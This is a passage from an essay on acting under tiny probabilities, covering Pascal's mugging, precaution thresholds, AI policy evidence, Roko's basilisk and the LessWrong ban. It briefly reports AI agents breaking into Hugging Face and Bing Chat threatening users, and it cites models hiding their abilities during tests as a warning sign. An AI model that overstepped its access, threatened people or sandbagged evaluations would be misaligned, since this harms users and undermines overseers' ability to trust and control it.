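In the last two rows, the bigger claim is worth less. Karnofsky found this intuitive, since a threat to harm one person deserves to be taken more seriously than an equally baseless threat to harm a hundred. His formula also makes a much larger correction than people usually do. Someone who assumed that the estimate of 1,000 was 99.99% likely to be worthless might feel very cautious, but would still value the act at 0.1, a hundred times what his formula gives. If the estimate were a million, they would value the act at 100.

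However, most of the scepticism comes from the shape of the prior. A bell curve has very thin tails, so extreme values are almost impossible. With a standard deviation of 1, the prior chance that a given act is worth 1,000 or more is about one in 10 to the power of 217,000. The philosopher Toby Ord commented under the post that this is the wrong kind of distribution for Pascal's mugging.

The result depends heavily on the prior. Suppose you believe that one act in 10,000 is worth 1,000 and the rest are worth nothing. The same rough estimate of 1,000 is now about 1.65 times as probable if the act is valuable as it is if the act is worthless, and the adjusted value is 0.165 instead of 0.001. If you replace 1,000 with a million throughout but keep the probability at one in 10,000, the adjusted value rises to 165, and the mugger's argument works again. Karnofsky's method defeats that argument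 only if you already believe that vast payoffs are rare enough, which is the point in dispute.

Even so, shrinking is good practice for ordinary rough estimates, and Karnofsky trusted the intuition behind it more than the formula. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story with a similar idea. A friend advises Pascal to plan for the possibility that he will misjudge the value of future offers. This gives him a reason to refuse some offers that will look attractive when he hears them, but in other cases a mugger can overcome the plan by promising more.

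### The case for taking the bet

Some philosophers accept that a tiny chance of a vast good can be better than a certain but smaller one. Wilkinson calls this view fanaticism and defends it with a choice between two donations. You can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly save one person from malaria, or to research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research will almost certainly fail, but it has a minute chance of allowing an endless number of happy lives. Fanaticism implies that the research is the better choice however small that chance is, provided the payoff is large enough.

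Beckstead and Thomas show how a series of trades that each seem reasonable can lead you to give up a certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. In their example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and you accept. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by 0.1% of its current value. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

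Each trade seemed to be an improvement, yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first. According to Beckstead and Thomas, any theory has to respond in one of three ways:

- A timid theory rejects one of the trades, so at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny loss of probability.
- A reckless theory accepts the last ticket. This is close to what Wilkinson calls fanaticism.
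- A non-transitive theory approves of every trade but denies that the last ticket is better than the first.

Bounded utility and thresholds are both timid, and their odd results are examples of the problems timidity causes. Wilkinson describes a stranger problem for people who reject fanaticism. Suppose you think a certain small good is at least as good as some long shot. You are also very uncertain how much happiness there was in the ancient Indus Valley, which you can't affect. If you give extreme values enough probability, adding this uncertainty to both options makes the long shot better by a rule that almost everybody accepts. The long shot is at least as likely to reach any given total value, and more likely to reach some totals. So you should take the long shot. But you also know that if you spent years on archaeology and found out exactly how happy the Indus Valley was, you would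 go back to thinking the long shot no better than the certain good, whatever you discovered. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

Recklessness is no easier to accept. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units with a chance of 1/2, 4 units with a chance of 1/4, 8 with a chance of 1/8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so a reckless person prefers it to any prize it can pay, and would always swap their winnings for another go. Reckless people also find it hard not to obsess over infinite payoffs. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future society that could build a wonderful world but spends nearly everything on research into achieving infinite value, because it can never be completely certain that the research is hopeless.

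In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), Russell examined Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument and a related one from Beckstead and Thomas about distant galaxies. Russell found that the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism, although narrower versions can support it. No proposed theory avoids all these problems, so any argument that depends on choosing one doesn't warrant much confidence.

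### Refusing without settling the dispute

You don't have to choose one of these methods to decide about Roko's AI. You will refuse to help it if you ignore chances of a few in a billion, put a low enough limit on how bad an outcome can be, or use Karnofsky's formula with his prior.

Fanaticism appears to be the exception, but a fanatic needs to know which act makes the vast outcome more likely. In the earlier example with two rival AIs, a small change in one guess reversed the answer. A fanatic would also have to compare helping Roko's AI with every other way of pursuing an enormous payoff. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that even people obsessed with infinite value might do best by promoting humanity's long-term survival and flourishing, because a thriving civilisation would be best placed to achieve it. This is a reason to prevent disasters rather than to appease an AI.

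To test an argument based on a tiny probability of enormous harm, you can multiply the harm by a million. If the case for acting becomes a million times stronger without any new evidence, its strength comes from a number anyone could make up. You can also vary the probability within the range you could defend. If that changes which action is better, you don't know enough to rely on the calculation.

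Some long shots would pass both tests. If good evidence showed that a vaccine programme had a one in a billion chance of saving a trillion lives, its expected benefit would be 1,000 lives, and you would have to decide how much such a small chance should count. The basilisk doesn't raise that problem, because nobody has evidence that helping reduces the danger.

### Why a 1% risk is not a mugging

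People sometimes dismiss any argument with high stakes as a Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky complained about this in *Pascal's Muggle* and regretted inventing the term. A mugging needs a tiny probability as well as an enormous payoff, as the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on Pascal's mugging stresses.

A 1% risk is 100 trillion times as likely as the mugger's magic in Bostrom's story. A 1% chance of losing a $300,000 house is an expected loss of $3,000, and no unusual theory is needed to explain why you might insure against it. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* notes that people routinely take precautions against risks of one in a million. Carlsmith's estimate of a more than 10% chance of catastrophe from AI may be wrong, but comparing it to Bostrom's mugging does not refute it.

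If anything, people tend to take 1% risks too lightly. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and another in which many considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

Roko's own probability estimates for the basilisk are also far higher than those in a Pascal's mugging, so someone who accepts them can't dismiss the threat just because it is unlikely.

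## How strict the standard should be

A 1% chance that something is true is far too little to justify believing it, but it can be enough to justify acting. People arguing about future AI often confuse the two standards. Some reject any action because nobody has proved the danger, while others treat the need for action as proof that the danger is real.

A 2026 opinion column in The Indian Express, *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, discusses Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The columnist distrusts such numbers because nobody has an empirical method for calculating them, but adds that "rejecting the prediction does not require rejecting the precaution".

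### When to act on something you don't believe

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, and the loss has a probability of p if you do nothing. Taking the precaution costs C whatever happens. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. The precaution is therefore worthwhile when

p × L > C, which means p > C / L.

For example, suppose a landlord can pay $300 to replace a boiler valve that will cause $30,000 of damage if it is faulty. The threshold for replacing it is a 1% chance of a fault (300/30,000). If the chance is 2%, the landlord should replace the valve while still believing it is probably fine.

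Many precautions work only some of the time. If a precaution prevents the loss in a fraction e of cases, the threshold rises to C / (e × L). A new valve that prevented half the damage, on average, would be worth buying only if the chance of a fault was above 2%. If e is zero, as it is for donating to appease Roko's AI, no probability is high enough to justify the precaution.

The threshold also determines how strong the evidence must be. Suppose one valve in 1,000 is faulty. To reach the 1% threshold, the landlord needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10, such as a noise that faulty valves make ten times as often as working ones. To conclude that the valve is more likely faulty than not, the landlord would need a ratio of about 1,000.

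The formula relies on expected value, so it has all the same problems when p is tiny and L is enormous. It works best when people can defend their estimates of both.

### Inductive risk

In 1953, the philosopher of science Richard Rudner made a related argument about belief itself. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how strong the evidence must be before they accept it. Rudner argued that this should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

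Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that the probability is about right, and that judgement could also be mistaken.

Heather Douglas strengthened the argument in 2000 by looking at decisions that scientists make long before they report a probability. In one case, pathologists studying whether dioxin causes cancer examined the same slides of rat livers on several occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting every doubtful growth as a tumour risks needless regulation, while counting none risks leaving people exposed to a poison. AI researchers make a similar choice when they set the cut-off for calling a model's answer misaligned.

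Douglas also set a limit on this role for values. The harm an error would do can affect how much evidence is enough, but it isn't evidence. Wanting dioxin to be harmless gives nobody a reason to think that it is. Likewise, the horror of Roko's punishment doesn't make it more likely, though it could justify an easy precaution on weaker evidence than usual if anyone knew of one that worked.

### Nordmann's case against "if and then"

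The threshold formula is useful only to people who keep track of p, and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argues that people who speculate about technology tend to lose track of it. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) criticised debates about whether nanotechnology would let people live forever or connect their minds to machines. His main complaint was that both enthusiasts and opponents foreshortened the conditional, meaning that they slid from "if this were possible" to "we must now deal with it".

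Nordmann accepts that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounts to murder. In the foreshortened version, the "if" disappears, and anyone who doubts that research will soon bring immortality is already complicit in murder. People then seem obliged to support the research, however unlikely it is to succeed.

Dropping the "if" means setting p to 1. The student who gave AI a 20% chance of taking over entry-level translation valued that career at $44,000 a year. Setting p to 1 would cut that figure to $20,000 and make electrical work look twice as good. The same error occurs in Roko's argument when "if an AI punished people who held back, you would wish you had helped" becomes "you should help, because the AI will punish you".

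Extrapolating a trend can lead people to treat something that might happen as something that will. In 2002, paralysed patients with brain–computer interfaces could transmit 2 bits a minute. Four years later they could transmit 40, and according to the draft minutes of a workshop, they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that there was no trend, because controlling a device by concentrating is not an early stage of transmitting thoughts. The workshop and Nordmann both turned out to be partly right. In 2023, two research groups reported brain implants that let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. But the implants decode attempts to move the muscles used in speech, and can't read thoughts in general.

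Nordmann prefers the way people have approached global warming. They first checked that the trend was real, then looked for ways to slow it with means they already had, rather than starting by working out an ethics for life under water.

His second objection is that ethical concern is scarce. While ethicists debated machines that might one day read minds, they paid less attention to deep brain stimulation. Its implanted electrodes already relieved tremors and severe depression, but they could also alter patients' moods.

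Finally, Nordmann argues that some questions about transformed humans are unintelligible. We can imagine playing the piano better, but we have no standpoint from which to judge whether humanity would be better if more people were like Gandhi. This objection has less force against influence claims, because people can understand what it would mean for a superintelligent AI to hurt them even if they can't imagine its mind.

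Nordmann applied his criticism to AI. In 2006, Nick Bostrom had written that assuming human-level AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom concluded that we should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann compared this argument to creationists' demand for equal treatment because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution. Nordmann was right that uncertainty doesn't make two possibilities equally likely. But he described intelligent machines as something that "remains incredible", and AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected. Ethicists who followed his advice in 2007 would have had little reason to think about AI.

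### Roache's reply and Grunwald's compromise

In 2008, the philosopher Rebecca Roache replied that speculation is a red herring. On her view, ethicists should ask what is most valuable and how to get more of it, whether or not the issue is current or likely to arise. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, summarise her main argument as follows:

1. Some speculative possibilities may be very harmful or very beneficial.
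2. We should find out which are which, so that we can avoid the harmful ones and pursue the beneficial ones. This takes ethical analysis.
3. So we should give ethical consideration to future possibilities.

Roache adds that we often take unlikely outcomes seriously when enough is at stake. If a child is trapped in a cave and will probably be dead before anyone arrives, we still send a rescue team.

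King and colleagues object that the argument leaves open which possibilities deserve attention. If every possible harm qualifies, ethicists have infinitely many to consider. In their version of the cave example, several children are lost in different caves and there aren't enough rescuers to search every cave at once. The team should then start where it has the best chance of finding a child alive.

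Roache also gives the example that bacteria might one day resist every antibiotic, a future problem she considers well worth our attention now. King and colleagues reply that resistance is already a problem, and that penicillin-resistant bacteria complicated influenza cases in the 1957–58 pandemic. They still accept that she is partly right, because people who considered only current and imminent problems would fail to prepare for some disasters. They would allow speculation but weigh it against more pressing work, according to how likely each outcome is and how much good or harm it would do.

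The threshold formula can account for both views. The scarce attention Nordmann discusses is part of C, and the values Roache discusses determine L. Thinking about an unlikely danger for an afternoon takes little effort, so the threshold for doing that is much lower than the threshold for spending money on it. But nobody has time to think about every conceivable danger, so there has to be some reason to choose a particular one, such as a plausible mechanism.

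Armin Grunwald takes a middle position between Nordmann and Roache. In *Explorative Nanophilosophy*, he argues that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies if people make clear what kind of knowledge about the future they are relying on and don't present the result as applied ethics, which guides real decisions. He calls this explorative philosophy, and its purpose is to help us understand our concepts and ourselves. The basilisk is a good subject for it because it has helped people think about threats, prediction and personal identity, which they can do without donating.

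Later writers have defended speculation on similar grounds. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that it can reveal neglected values and let people ask questions that would otherwise go unasked. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, replies to Nordmann that people can imagine a future to expose the assumptions behind today's plans, not only to predict it. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, warn that requiring all bioethics to show the same kind of practical impact could wrongly restrict speculative work.

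These defences are persuasive, but they justify only exploring an idea. Someone who wants other people to give up money or freedom because of it needs evidence as well.

### Where a thought experiment applies

Hansson uses what he calls the scope criterion to decide when an imaginary case matters. An example is relevant to a theory only if the theory is meant to cover that kind of situation. For example, you can't refute a theory of how birds fly by studying butterflies.

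Functional decision theory is supposed to cover agents who can predict one another exactly, so a philosopher can take the story of Alice reading Bob's source code seriously as a test of the theory. The philosopher need not also take it seriously as a warning, because the story doesn't bear on practical advice for donors, who have no source code to read.

Hansson adds that many moral philosophers assume, without argument, that their theories apply to every imaginable creature and situation. They also assume that our intuitions remain reliable in bizarre cases, although we developed those intuitions in ordinary life. Changing a theory to give better answers in unrealistic cases may also make its answers worse in real ones. Pascal's mugging, for example, is a fair objection to a theory of rational choice that claims to cover every possible bet, but a much weaker objection to using expected value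 to decide whether to buy insurance.

### Polywater and recombinant DNA

The polywater scare shows how the standard for action can work in practice. In 1969, a letter in *Nature* warned that polywater, a supposed new form of water, could destroy all life on Earth if it escaped, because it would grow by converting ordinary water into more of itself. Some people proposed precautions, but the claimed properties were chemically very implausible, and scientists soon showed that polywater didn't exist. Hansson uses the case to show that people can dismiss even a doomsday story when science doesn't support its mechanism.

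Recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, was different because it undoubtedly existed. In July 1974, soon after the first experiments succeeded, researchers voluntarily postponed some of the work. At a conference in February 1975, they agreed that the dangers were manageable, and they then resumed their experiments with safeguards. Because the pause lasted only about seven months and gave them time to study the risks, they could think it worthwhile without believing that a disaster was likely.

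Hansson is more worried about what happened next. There is now a great deal of evidence that the technology can be used safely, but 44 years after the pause ended, some activists still described the technology's effects as largely unknown and potentially disastrous. Precautions can also outlive their purpose. In the early 1980s, many countries banned men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better blood tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but many countries still had one when Hansson wrote in 2020.

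When people estimate the downsides of a precaution, they should include the risk that it will outlast the reason for it. Setting a review date, as the DNA researchers in effect did, reduces that risk.

### How much evidence should AI policy require?

Governments now face the same problem with AI. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI, saying that policy must be based on empirical evidence. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

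The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in July 2024 that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to inform policy. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, they explain that nobody has past data for calibrating such estimates.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that demanding too much evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from appearing. AI companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents may be used against them in court. If a company would keep quiet whether or not its systems were dangerous, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence that they are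 safe.

A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and those successes made it easier to disregard engineers' warnings. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation. This is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, though an interested party can still be right. The same check applies to people warning about AI, some of whom work for companies that would benefit from particular rules.

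Casper and colleagues' proposal depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce evidence. Their 15 goals include registering advanced models, reporting serious incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess the risks.

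Kapoor and Narayanan explained their position more fully in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. They accept some precaution, but say that a measure needs a stronger justification if it restricts people because of harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. Restricting which models companies may release could do all three. They argue that it would also gain only a few months, because openly available models are not far behind the best ones. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by strengthening hospitals' computer systems and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

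The two sides therefore agree on more than their slogans suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency requirements, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as measures that people on both sides support. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) calls for governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal, which is also the purpose of process regulation.

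Their remaining disagreement is mostly about expensive measures. To see why, suppose an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion. The other figures here are also invented:

| Measure | Cost | Share of disasters it prevents | Worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | $100 million | 1% | 1% |
| A long pause in development | $200 billion | 50% | 40% |

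People who put the risk at 5% and people who put it at 30% should both support incident reporting and reject the pause. They can disagree about the probability as long as they agree on whether it is above or below each policy's threshold. This partly answers the complaint that the probabilities are unreliable.

If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, the threshold for the pause falls to 0.4%, and many people who worry about extinction would consider even that figure far too low. But the result also depends on whether the pause works. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures based on fears of superintelligent AI would make things much worse. If they are right, the 50% in the table should be negative, and no probability of disaster would justify the pause. Supporters of a pause therefore have to defend their estimates of both its effects and the danger.

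The dispute has become more urgent since May. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that safety concerns dominated public discussion of AI in September, partly because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Meta's chief AI officer has also warned that superintelligence is arriving. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, saying it "can't wait until 2027". AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had recently said Congress had "maybe a year" to act.

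Sceptics think warnings about future AI distract from present problems. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* (2026) asks who approves the use of AI systems, who checks their output and who is accountable when they fail. It also cites the tobacco industry to warn that AI companies could steer regulators towards hypothetical dangers and away from the companies' own conduct.

The Hugging Face incident is evidence that AI agents can do serious things their developers didn't intend, so this kind of risk is no longer purely hypothetical. It supports stricter controls on how companies test their agents. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, and almost no evidence about whether a pause would help.

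### Four working norms

Some rules of practice follow from these arguments, although each has critics.

Anyone who uses the "then" part of a claim about future AI should also state the "if" and roughly how likely they think it is. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to estimating the likelihood, since they believe that attaching numbers to speculation makes it look more respectable than it is. Giving a wide range, or saying only whether the probability is above the threshold for a particular action, can answer much of their objection. Nordmann might also object that debating an incredible future lends it credibility, even when everyone remembers the "if".

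The same standard should apply to hopes and fears. Someone who dismisses an AI catastrophe as speculation shouldn't defend AI companies by citing the diseases that future systems will cure. Sinha faults both the panic about rogue AI and the utopian hype for relying on the same broken metaphors. Predictions of benefits have a mixed record too. As King and colleagues recount, the geneticist Francis Collins suggested in 1999 that by 2010 doctors would be prescribing preventive drugs based on a patient's genes, but in 2010 genomic medicine was still having little effect on individual patients. Supporters of the precautionary principle would contest this standard, because a catastrophe may be irreversible and delaying a benefit usually isn't. That is a good reason to give the catastrophe a larger L, and so to act on a lower probability, but not to accept worse evidence for that probability.

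People who claim that a future AI should shape what we do now should say what would change their minds. If they can't name any observation or argument that would lower their estimate, others have little reason to rely on it. *AI as Normal Technology* includes predictions that readers can use to check whether AI is behaving like earlier technologies. A supporter of the basilisk could likewise predict what AI models would do if researchers let them pay to punish people who had refused to help create them. People who expect a sudden AI catastrophe can usually name warning signs, such as models that hide their abilities during tests. They may object that the decisive evidence would come too late, as it did with Challenger, but there were warnings before Challenger as well.

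The more burdensome or permanent a measure is, the more support the claim behind it should need. The first measures should impose little burden, be easy to reverse and be likely to produce evidence. Ansari and Hinton would say that there is no time to work up gradually. They have a point, because people can steer a technology most easily when it is new, which is also when they know least about its effects. Urueña discusses this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Critics of regulation worry instead that each mild measure will make the next, stricter one easier to pass. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. Casper and colleagues answer that reporting rules will lead to stricter laws only if the reports persuade lawmakers that stricter laws are needed.

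Under this norm, even a modest probability can justify drastic action if the loss would be great enough and the time is short enough. But supporters of the action still need evidence that it would reduce the danger, and a short deadline is not evidence of that.

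## Acting on the verdict and telling others

An assessment can end in one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | When it fits | What you do next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set aside | A necessary step fails, or nothing you could do would change the outcome | Spend no more time on the claim unless particular evidence appears |
| Keep watching | The mechanism could work, but there is little evidence and no useful precaution you can afford | Choose a few signs to look for and a date to check them |
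| Investigate | A study you can afford could change your decision | Fix the question and the budget |
| Act | The probability is above the threshold for a measure that works | Take the measure and set a review date |

You can set a claim aside without proving it false. You can set the basilisk aside because nobody has evidence that helping to build the AI would make anyone safer. The claim that a future AI will remember who was polite to chatbots could be worth monitoring, since companies might start using old conversations to sort their customers.

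New evidence, a cheaper test or a better precaution can justify changing the verdict on a claim in either direction, but a more frightening description of the same threat can't.

Investigating is worthwhile only if the answer could change what you do. The student who gives AI a 43% chance of taking over entry-level translation should choose electrical work, which pays $40,000 a year. If they could find out before enrolling whether the translation jobs would survive, they would choose translation if the answer was yes, and their average pay would rise to about $45,700. Knowing for certain would be worth up to $5,700 a year, so it makes sense to spend a week interviewing translation agencies even if that gives only part of the answer. A donor worried about the basilisk has nobody to interview, and another week of thought probably won't change their reasons for keeping their money.

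### When to stop thinking about a claim

Defenders of the basilisk can respond to any objection by changing the argument. If someone objects that the AI gains nothing by punishing people, a defender can reply that perhaps it follows an unusual decision theory. If someone objects that people can't predict the AI, a defender can reply that perhaps a rough idea of it is enough. Answering a new variant may take much longer than inventing it.

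Being unable to answer a variant is also weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose each variant is wrong, but there is a 5% chance you can't answer it because it is confusing or you are tired. If you read 20 variants and they are independent, the chance of getting stuck on at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Even if you were certain to get stuck when the claim is true, getting stuck would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.64, or about 1.6. After 50 variants, the ratio is below 1.1. People who read every version they can find will almost certainly get stuck on one, so they learn almost nothing from getting stuck.

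Deciding in advance what would reopen the question works better than answering every variant of a claim. When you reach a verdict, you can write down which step failed and what would make you reconsider. For the basilisk, that list might include a developer's plan to train an AI to punish its opponents. You then only need to check whether a new variant supplies something on the list, which a version that replaces the AI with an alien does not.

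Such a rule could keep you from correcting a mistake, because a good argument can rightly change your mind without any new observation. The rule should therefore make an exception for an argument that fixes the failed step. If you are frightened, it would help to ask someone who isn't to judge whether the argument does that.

### Readers who can't stop worrying

Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, writes in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) that about once a month a new user arrives at the site worried about the basilisk or some other form of acausal extortion. When other users explained why the threat doesn't work, the newcomer would ask about some special case they hadn't covered, and no amount of explanation seemed to be enough. Raemon thinks many of these newcomers are in an anxiety loop, in which looking for reassurance keeps the worry going.

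One reader replied that they had been thinking about the subject for about ten months. They had recently tried to face their fears by reading several pages about it, including Raemon's, but still felt stuck. Raemon had suggested an essay by Andrew Critch, which argues that dealings between distant superintelligent AIs would be more like a society with shared norms than a single blackmailer and victim. Raemon hoped the essay would give anxious readers something more interesting to think about, but this reader said it made the idea "a bit more scary".

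Raemon advises people to sleep, exercise, spend time with friends and consider seeing a therapist. A commenter added that the therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade. If the worry is persistent and intrusive, Raemon recommends asking a psychiatrist about anxiety or depression, and guesses that this would be relevant in more than 30% of cases lasting over a month. Raemon also suggests asking a friend for one or two serious conversations, preferably in person, to understand the problem well enough to move on. Asking for only one or two makes it easier for the friend to agree.

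Raemon admits these are guesses, having never seen anyone go from very worried to not worried. But they are sensible and mostly harmless, and explaining more has a poor record.

Raemon also argues for no longer thinking about acausal extortion, because if it is dangerous, thinking about it makes the danger worse, and if it isn't, worrying is mostly a waste of time. This leaves out a case Raemon lists elsewhere in the post, in which the danger is real and you can do something practical about it. The argument is therefore sound only for someone who has looked for a useful action and found none. It would be bad advice for the student, who can change courses. Raemon makes a similar distinction, saying that the risk of AI killing everyone this century deserves to be understood and then acted on.

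The right verdict can also depend on who is asking. One commenter agreed that AIs probably can't extort people this way, but worried about what advanced AIs might do to one another once they exist. A researcher could reasonably investigate that, but Raemon thinks it is a poor project for someone in distress. Raemon compares it to texting an ex at 2 a.m., because both should wait until the urge is weaker.

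### The 2010 ban

LessWrong first responded to the basilisk by stopping people from discussing it. Roko had mentioned that someone at the Singularity Institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky replied angrily, partly in capital letters, and called Roko an idiot. He then deleted the post and its comments and banned the topic for several years.

Yudkowsky gave two reasons at the time. He wanted to spare people nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail anyone who thought about them in enough detail. He added that he doubted anyone knew enough detail for that. Many readers understandably concluded that he believed Roko.

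A few months later, an anonymous editor added an account of the deletion to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong, and inferred that LessWrong's users accepted the argument. RationalWiki remained the main source on the subject for years, because LessWrong's users couldn't explain on their own site what Roko had argued or why most of them rejected it. In 2014, the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and Slate published an article calling it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time.

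That year, Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko and regretted not making clear that he thought Roko's version was wrong. He had worried that some unknown variant might work. He thought the probability of harm didn't matter, because reading about such variants could harm people and had no benefit. He still defended the general policy of not spreading possible hazards, and said he was leaving out further objections to the basilisk in case his reasoning had a flaw.

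Yudkowsky's case for the deletion is a mere possibility argument, and it fails Hansson's test of alternative causes because a ban could also harm readers. The ban left worried people without a rebuttal, and the secrecy attracted many more readers to the idea. Yudkowsky says he had no idea this would happen, but even in 2010 he could have seen that open discussion lets people find mistakes.

### How many people were distressed?

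Nobody knows how many people the basilisk has frightened. LessWrong quotes the writer Gwern, a user of the site, as saying that only a few users seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. Slate claimed that at least some members believed everything needed to make it dangerous. LessWrong replies that sources making such claims have cited no evidence except the moderation itself, but accepts that the ban made good information hard to collect.

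The two sides are partly counting different things. A person can reject an argument and still be anxious about it, so even if few people believe it, more could be anxious. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that "nobody has actually been bitten" by the basilisk, he meant that no one had given a future AI a reason to hurt them. That could be true even if some readers had nightmares about it.

Raemon's estimate of one newcomer a month is the most useful figure, though it includes other kinds of acausal extortion. That is about a dozen people a year, not counting anyone who worried in private. We can't calculate what share of readers are affected, because nobody has counted how many people read about the basilisk and soon forgot it.

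### Silence or open rebuttal

Yudkowsky treated the basilisk as a possible information hazard, which Nick Bostrom defines as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Instructions for making a dangerous germ are a clear example. The name "basilisk" comes from a more direct hazard, in which the information hurts whoever perceives it. David Langford introduced this use in "BLIT", a 1988 story about images that destroy the minds of people who see them.

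The basilisk involves two supposed hazards that need different handling. One is that an AI will punish people for knowing about it, which depends on a mechanism that very probably fails. The other is that the story will upset some readers, which it can do even though the argument is bad. A warning and a clear rebuttal are reasonable ways to deal with that distress. Years of silence would make sense only if the punishment were a serious possibility.

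Silence is most useful when few people know the information and a rebuttal wouldn't make it harmless. For example, explaining why nobody should follow instructions for making a germ doesn't stop the instructions from working. A frightening argument loses force when people see its flaw, except perhaps for those caught in an anxiety loop, but a public rebuttal also introduces the argument to people who had never heard of it. In his paper on information hazards, Bostrom advises that the best response is often to carry on as if the hazard didn't exist, which would have avoided both the shouting and the publicity.

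The ban is a well-known example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. LessWrong warns against drawing strong conclusions from one unusual incident. There is also a selection effect. The public doesn't hear about successful suppression, so nearly all the famous cases are failures.

Magazines and webcomics have already spread the basilisk, so silence about it can't achieve much. An open rebuttal is better when someone asks. It helps to give the verdict before describing the threat, and to name the step in the argument that fails. There is little reason to raise the subject with someone who hasn't asked, especially if they are prone to anxiety.

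Anyone trying to persuade others about ordinary AI risks has another reason not to mention the basilisk. Peter Hurford argues that people have a limited supply of "weirdness points", so promoting several strange ideas at once makes each less likely to be heard. Ozy Frantz replies that looking weird can attract an audience open to new ideas. Frantz may be right about a blog's readers, but Hurford's argument probably applies better to a legislator with ten minutes to spare.

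### The Zizians

People who want to show that ideas like the basilisk are dangerous may point to the Zizians, a small group with roots in the Bay Area's rationalist community. Outsiders named the group after Jack "Ziz" LaSota, whom the authorities describe as its apparent leader. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, an Associated Press report from early 2026, links the group to six deaths and says members appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI.

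| Deaths | Defendant | State of the case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emma Borhanian, a member, during an attack on a California landlord in 2022 | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, over the attack | Awaiting trial in early 2026 after several delays; Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty |
| Richard and Rita Zajko, in Pennsylvania in December 2022 | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko | Murder charge in June 2026; she denies killing them |
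| Curtis Lind, the landlord, in January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder | Awaiting trial in early 2026 |
| David Maland, a border agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member, in a Vermont shootout in January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut, over Maland's death | She pleads not guilty and could face the death penalty |

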